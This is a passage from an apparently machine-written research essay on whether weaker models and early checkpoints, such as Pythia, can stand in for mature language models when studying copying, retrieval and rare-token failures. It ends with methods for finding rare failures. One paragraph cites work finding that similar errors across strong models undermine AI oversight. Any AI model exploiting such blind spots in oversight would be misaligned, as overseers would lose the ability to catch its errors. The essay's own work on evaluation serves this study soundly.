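Across all ten models, the method repaired about 82% of these failures. The models could therefore copy most of the strings and failed only when a string was encoded as one particular token. The transformers that ignored the key had nearly the opposite fault, because their tokens were familiar but a step of the procedure was missing. This difference counts against the argument from rare inputs, at least for rare tokens.

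Tang and colleagues define a bad token by the model's behaviour, not by how often it occurred in training, so many of their tokens may not be undertrained. They also report far more tokens than Land and Bartolo, who confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B. One reason is that Tang and colleagues count any inexact answer as a failure, which could include a dropped space. Their high repair rate also depends on choosing the best split for each string. When they instead undid the last step that had formed each token, they repaired only 38% to 44% of failures across repetition, spelling and letter counting in three models.

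The repair also doesn't show whether the token's input vector or its output vector causes the failure, because splitting the string avoids using either one. If the input vector is close to its untrained value, attention heads may be unable to tell the token from others like it. If the output vector is the problem, an induction head could find the right token and still fail to raise its logit enough, because training has taught the model never to produce it. A researcher could distinguish these cases by keeping the original token in the input and measuring whether the model starts to write the string in smaller pieces. If it does, the model has read the token correctly and only the output vector is the problem.

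The errors models make when repeating these tokens also differ from the key-ignoring errors. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) describes misspellings, refusals, invented words, repetitions of the question and strings of random characters. Most of these would be gating errors. But the comparison isn't fair, because a request to repeat a single string contains no other value that the model could give by mistake. A fairer test would use an undertrained token as one of the values in Çakar and Pehlevan's stories and check whether the model gives the value of another key.

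The argument from rare inputs could be tested in Pythia, because its training data and their order are public. A researcher would count how often each token had occurred by each checkpoint, then compare the finished model with an early checkpoint, testing each on tokens it had seen 100 times. The early checkpoint should be from after the formation window, so that both models can copy. If they fail equally often and the same repairs work in both, the early checkpoint is a good proxy for these errors. If the finished model does much better, training on other tokens must have helped it copy rare ones.

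An input can also be rare because it arranges familiar tokens in an unusual way, as the flip-flop strings and Wen and colleagues' strings of repeated blocks do. Splitting tokens differently can't make these arrangements more familiar. If they expose a small inaccuracy in a circuit that training on ordinary text never corrects, an undertrained model might have a larger version of the same inaccuracy. This seems the more promising use of undertrained models, but nobody has made the comparison.

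### Too little training or a limit of the architecture

If undertraining causes a mature model's error, training on more examples of the right kind should remove it without any change to the architecture. An error caused by the architecture should persist regardless of the training data, and should depend on a property the architecture handles badly, such as length.

Some failures come from training. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that pretrained models copy and retrieve better forwards than backwards, and do poorly on some retrieval tasks that transformers can learn well when trained on them directly. By contrast, Veličković and colleagues prove that no training data can remove every copying error from the kind of transformer they consider once strings are long enough, though the proof doesn't establish whether that length matters in practice.

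The two explanations can also both be true. The fixed-state models in *Physics of Language Models* improved at recall between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, but their architecture made them learn it far more slowly than transformers did, so the same amount of training left them undertrained. Adding data or changing the architecture would reduce the errors, so neither result alone would identify the cause.

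To test whether lack of practice causes failures on rare tokens, a researcher could continue training an open model on ordinary sentences containing half of the tokens it fails to repeat, keeping the other half as a control. If the model improves only on the tokens in the added sentences, lack of practice was the cause. For rare arrangements, she could add examples of up to 1,000 symbols to the training of models with two different position encodings, then test them at 1,000 and 4,000 symbols. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned models suggest what might happen. Training was enough for them to handle lopsided strings at the shorter length, but the longer length required a different position encoding.

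## Extrapolating from a weaker model to a stronger one

Researchers can examine a proxy in detail, but they want to understand a mature model whose failures they seldom observe. Conclusions from the proxy may not hold for the mature model, even if every measurement on the proxy is correct. Models change as they get larger and train longer, and the models that researchers compare often differ in more than size or training time.

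### What can change on the way up

A stronger model may have a mechanism that the proxy has not yet developed. In Pythia, copy suppression developed late enough that the same patch helped the early checkpoint and harmed the finished model. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar reversal on a task without names, in which the model completes the year a war ended. Replacing the activations at the starting year raised the score at step 1,000 and lowered it at the end of training, at all three model sizes they tested.

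Some changes appear only in large models that have been trained for long enough. Biderman and colleagues tested Pythia on arithmetic and trivia questions. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with how often the relevant terms had appeared in training only after step 65,000, 45% of the way through the run. Smaller models showed little sign of this, perhaps because they rarely answered correctly. A researcher who used a 1B model or an early checkpoint of a larger one as a proxy would have concluded that frequency hardly matters.

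A minor class of error can also become the main one without any new mechanism, if the main class shrinks faster as models grow. The invented model ignored the requested name on 19% of trials and matched a similar name on 1%. Suppose each step up in model size divides the first rate by ten and the second by three. After four steps the rates are 0.0019% and 0.0123%, and wrong matches have gone from 5% of the errors to 87%.

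Two studies of errors in written reasoning found shifts of this general kind. *ARBOR* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions. The larger models made most kinds of needless repetition less often, but the kinds of mistake associated with wrong answers did not become rarer. In *SymDiag* (2026), small models often made arithmetic errors or left out a premise, while structural failures were more prominent in larger models. *SymDiag* reports shares of errors, so structural failures could have become more prominent only because other errors declined. Its four models also came from three developers, so they differed in more than size.

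*CritICL* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared the failure types of small and large models within two families, and found that the pooled errors of three smaller models resembled the large model's more closely than any single small model's errors did. This is a good reason to use several proxies, though a similar mix of failure types doesn't show that the causes are the same.

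### Differences that look like effects of size

Pythia holds the training data and its order constant, but its models change shape as they grow:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Length of token vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 |

The 1B model has 128 attention heads, compared with 384 in the 410M model. If it made a copying error more often, the cause could be that it has fewer heads or layers. Comparing the 410M and 1.4B models avoids this problem because they have the same numbers of layers and heads, although the 1.4B model's learning rate is somewhat lower.

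Comparisons between model families are less reliable than comparisons within one. OLMo 7B had far more undertrained tokens than a Pythia model of about the same size, and the obvious difference was the training corpus. Çakar and Pehlevan's two transformers were the same size but were pretrained on sequences of different lengths, and only one of them went on to learn long chains of look-ups. If either pair had also differed in size, a researcher could easily have attributed the result to size.

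*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) shows that model size and similarity between errors can be poor guides to an error's cause. The researchers asked models to count the words in a list of 3 to 15. This isn't quite retrieval, since the prompt doesn't state the answer, but it does contain all the information needed. Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number when the true count was odd, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B gave the same mid-range number for most of the longer lists. Two Qwen 2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, shared the 27B model's preference for even numbers. But reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward network corrected 20% to 25% of the Qwen models' failures on odd-length lists and only 5.5% of Gemma 27B's.

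The 72B Qwen model showed a weaker preference for even numbers than the two smaller models. The researchers ran it at 4-bit precision and the smaller ones at 16-bit, so the difference may not be due to size.

Training after pretraining, which teaches a model to follow instructions, can change the target again. The Qwen models already preferred even numbers after pretraining, and instruction tuning strengthened that preference. OLMo 2 32B changed more, as its wrong answers tended to be small numbers after pretraining and later stages moved them towards the middle of the range. Pythia models have had only pretraining, so at best they resemble the pretrained version of a commercial model, which outsiders usually can't test.

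Public checkpoints can be too far apart to show exactly when a failure peaks, and some may be faulty. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on the two-name task was lowest at step 1,000, but the neighbouring public checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the real low point could lie anywhere between them. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) reports that the Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 appears to come from a different training run. The parameters at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, but the checkpoint between them doesn't fit the series. Anyone who examined it might report a sudden change in the circuit followed by a recovery. Measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints takes little compute and would catch such a fault.

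### Comparing models one input at a time

To predict a large model's failures from a small one's, a researcher needs to know whether the two fail on the same inputs. The classic study of this question, *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), used BERT, an older kind of language model, on three classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

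In a direct comparison, BERT-Large seemed worse than BERT-Base on 4.5% of inputs and better on 7%. But two copies of BERT-Base that differed only in the random seed of their final training stage disagreed on about 8% of inputs, though their overall accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points. Most of the apparent effect of size could therefore have been chance.

To separate the effect of model size from noise, Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten models of each size and fine-tuned each one five times per task. For every input, they calculated the share of runs at each size that got it right, then subtracted the smaller size's share from the larger's. As a baseline, they split the models into two groups, each with five small and five large models. Because both groups had the same mix of sizes, any difference between them had to be noise.

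Let $D(t)$ be the share of inputs on which the large models' score minus the small models' score is $t$ or lower, and let $D'(t)$ be the same share for the mixed groups. For a negative $t$, they prove that, on average over random seeds,

$$\text{share of inputs on which the larger model is truly worse} \;\ge\; D(t) - D'(t)$$

For BERT-Mini and BERT-Large on the sentence task, $D(-0.4)$ was 4.22% and $D'(-0.4)$ was 0.35%, so the larger model was worse on at least 3.87% of inputs. Across the three tasks, this lower bound ranged from 1% to 4%, while overall accuracy rose by 2 to 10 points.

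Some of these inputs were mislabelled. The first author inspected sentence pairs that Mini nearly always got right and Large nearly always got wrong, along with a comparison group of other pairs, without knowing which were which. The labels were correct for 66% of the first group and 86% of the comparison group. Mislabelling therefore explains only part of the effect, and the researchers couldn't find a pattern in the rest.

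They also asked whether an input that gains from one increase in size tends to gain from the next. Across all inputs the correlation was zero, which is misleading because an input that goes from always wrong to always right can't improve further. Among inputs on which the middle-sized model did about equally well, the correlation between gains from Mini to Medium and gains from Medium to Large ranged from 0.03 to 0.33. With sizes closer together (Small, Medium and Base), it ranged from 0.07 to 0.40. An input's gain from one step therefore only weakly predicts its gain from the next, and the relationship is weaker for larger steps.

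Newer work covers the kind of model that matters here. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of five Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The copies differ in their initial parameters and in how the data was shuffled. To measure how often two copies chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question, they used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

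where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa had settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, this means that two copies give the same answer to about 63% of questions. Their overall accuracies were close, with the exception of two 410M runs that suffered sudden jumps in loss and finished well below the other eight.

These questions test knowledge, so agreement on copying errors could be higher or lower. But the result fits the wide variation between seeds that Liu and colleagues saw on flip-flop strings. It also suggests that broad patterns, such as the dip on the two-name task, are more repeatable than individual errors. Dahiya and Blondin found in two GPT-2 runs that copying again became important before suppression, although a different head did the suppressing in each run.

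*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah, 2026) measured how much the errors of small and large image classifiers overlap, using five seeds at each size to control for noise. The smallest network, with 22,000 parameters, misclassified 58.3% of images, and one with 4.7 million parameters misclassified 24.7%. Of the images that at least one of the two got wrong, both got 35% wrong. This overlap would have been 42% if the small network had also misclassified every image the large one did, and 21% if their errors had been independent.

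Those figures imply that the small network failed on about 87% of the images that the large one got wrong, compared with the 58% expected by chance. The small network's errors were a useful but incomplete guide to the large network's errors.

A similar result in models that read text and images suggests that such errors are mostly real. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) sampled 1,300 questions that a smaller model had answered correctly and a larger one had not. Human reviewers checked part of the sample, and their findings suggest that at least 84% of the larger model's errors were real failures rather than the result of faulty questions. The checks don't rule out chance differences between training runs, though.

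*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that their mistakes became more alike as ability rose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models also made more similar mistakes when they shared a developer or a base architecture. The best guide to a strong model's errors may therefore be another strong model from the same developer, but its failures would be just as hard to catch.

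### How far the evidence reaches

The full account of copying and suppression in Pythia covers models only up to 1 billion parameters, and the extra seeds only up to 410 million. Tigges and colleagues traced the two-name algorithm from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, an 18-fold range. The largest OPT model, from 2022, has 175 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as the top of that range. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, whereas the OLMo-2-7B checkpoints that Bayram studied were trained on up to 3.9 trillion.

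OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their frontier models, so outsiders can't say exactly how far they are extrapolating. A mechanism that stays the same over an 18-fold range of sizes may well stay the same over the next doubling, but that is a much less safe assumption for a model with several dozen times as many parameters, more than ten times as much data, and post-training.

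### A test in six steps

A researcher can reduce these risks by using an explanation drawn from the proxy to predict something about the mature model. The procedure below uses the example of a model that confuses Mira with Mina in the invented list of locker codes.

1. Sort the proxy's failures by class, asking for someone else's code to separate wrong matches from cases where the model ignored the name.
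2. Discard failures in which the copying circuit is absent. A checkpoint from before the formation window shows what to expect without one.
3. State a causal hypothesis that could turn out to be false. For example, the matching head divides its attention between similar names, so sharpening its attention will repair the error, while strengthening the record of which name the question asked for will not.
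4. Follow each class of error up a ladder of sizes and checkpoints, and repeat both interventions at every rung.
5. Write down which inputs the mature model should fail on, before testing it.
6. Apply the same interventions to the failures that turn up there, and to similar inputs that the mature model gets right.

In step 4, the researcher should change one thing at a time, first comparing finished models of different sizes and then checkpoints of one model. Small steps are better than large ones, since the gains that Zhong and colleagues measured carried over more strongly between similar sizes. Using more than one seed for each size or checkpoint is also worth the compute. Zhong and colleagues could detect inputs on which the larger model was worse with only two pretrained models of each size. If an intervention stops working or reverses between one model and the next stronger one, the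 weaker model and any below it are no longer good proxies for that class of error.

The prediction in step 5 needs to be compared with a simple baseline. Long lists with similar names are hard for almost any model, so a rule based on list length and similarity of spelling might predict the mature model's failures as well as the proxy does. The results support the causal hypothesis only if it predicts failures better than this rule.

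Step 6 includes correct answers because a repair can work by pushing every answer in one direction. When Ait Hou and colleagues applied their feed-forward repair more widely in Qwen, it fixed 84 answers and broke 182. Suppose sharpening repairs 80% of the proxy's wrong matches. If the mature model's errors have the same cause and respond equally well, sharpening should repair about 16 out of 20 errors, and the chance of it repairing fewer than ten is below 0.1%.

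The last two steps can also give conflicting results. If the predictions hold but the repair does nothing, the models fail on the same inputs through different mechanisms. If the repair works on failures that the predictions missed, the models may share a mechanism but fail on different inputs.

### Finding failures with an imperfect proxy

Even a proxy with the wrong mechanism can make the mature model's failures easier to collect. Here is an invented example. A mature model fails on 1 input in 10,000. The researcher runs a proxy on a large pool of inputs and flags the 5% on which it does worst, and these turn out to hold 60% of the mature model's errors. The mature model's error rate on flagged inputs is then

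$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.0001}{0.05} = 0.0012$$

or 0.12%. Collecting 100 failures takes about 83,000 trials of the mature model instead of 1,000,000, a twelvefold saving.

A researcher can use a weaker model to decide where to look for failures in the mature model, whether or not the two fail for the same reason. For example, lists with similar names are worth testing even if different components cause the confusion in each model. Once she has found 100 failures in the mature model, she can study their causes there, and her conclusions no longer depend on the weaker model.

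She will find out early if the flags are useless, because in the first 10,000 flagged trials she should expect 12 failures if they work as described and only one if they are no better than a random choice. Running the proxy also takes compute. Finding 83,000 flagged inputs means running it on about 1.7 million. If it needs 1% of the mature model's compute per input, this adds the equivalent of 17,000 trials, and the overall reduction in compute is about tenfold.

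Some measured gains are well below twelvefold. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a probe used a model's early activations on corrupted prompts to predict whether the model would fail to recover the right answer. The 10% of inputs it rated riskiest contained 16.4% to 33.4% of the failures, or 1.64 to 3.34 times as many as a random 10% would. With gains of that size, collecting 100 failures would take about 300,000 to 610,000 trials. The smallest image classifier would have been a worse guide. It failed on 58% of images, which held 87% of the large network's errors, a gain of only 1.5. A proxy that fails too often is a poor filter, because flagging more than half of all inputs can't cut the number of trials in half.

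Much larger gains are possible in other settings. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied software agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The final version of the standing agent typically fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for anyone to learn from its falls alone. The researchers therefore trained a predictor on earlier, weaker versions, which failed more often, and used it to choose starting positions for testing the final version. Finding a first failure then took 3,100 times fewer attempts for the body and 198 times fewer for the car.

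Their approach assumes that earlier agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, and they acknowledge that it can't work if the failures look nothing alike. Retrying only the exact starting positions that had defeated earlier agents was less reliable, and in one case it found no failures because the final agent had learned to handle those positions. For language models, this suggests testing new prompts of the same kind, not only rerunning the prompts that the weaker model got wrong.

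The figure of 3,100 is for finding a single failure, which could be the easiest one to find. Estimating the overall failure rate requires sampling every kind of failure, and this reduced the number of attempts by less. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, Uesato and colleagues needed 34 times fewer attempts for the body and 14 times fewer for the car. They gave less weight to failures from starting positions that the predictor had made more likely to be selected. With this correction, a poor predictor makes the estimate converge more slowly but doesn't bias it, as long as every position that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected.

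The researcher with the locker codes needs a similar correction before she describes the mix of errors the mature model makes. Her 100 failures all come from flagged inputs, where errors like the proxy's are likely to be overrepresented. The other 40% of the mature model's errors occur on unflagged inputs, at a rate of about 1 in 24,000, so she would need about 240,000 trials to collect ten of them. If wrong matches make up 90% of the flagged failures and 20% of the unflagged ones, they make up $0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 20\%$, or 62%, of all the mature model's errors.
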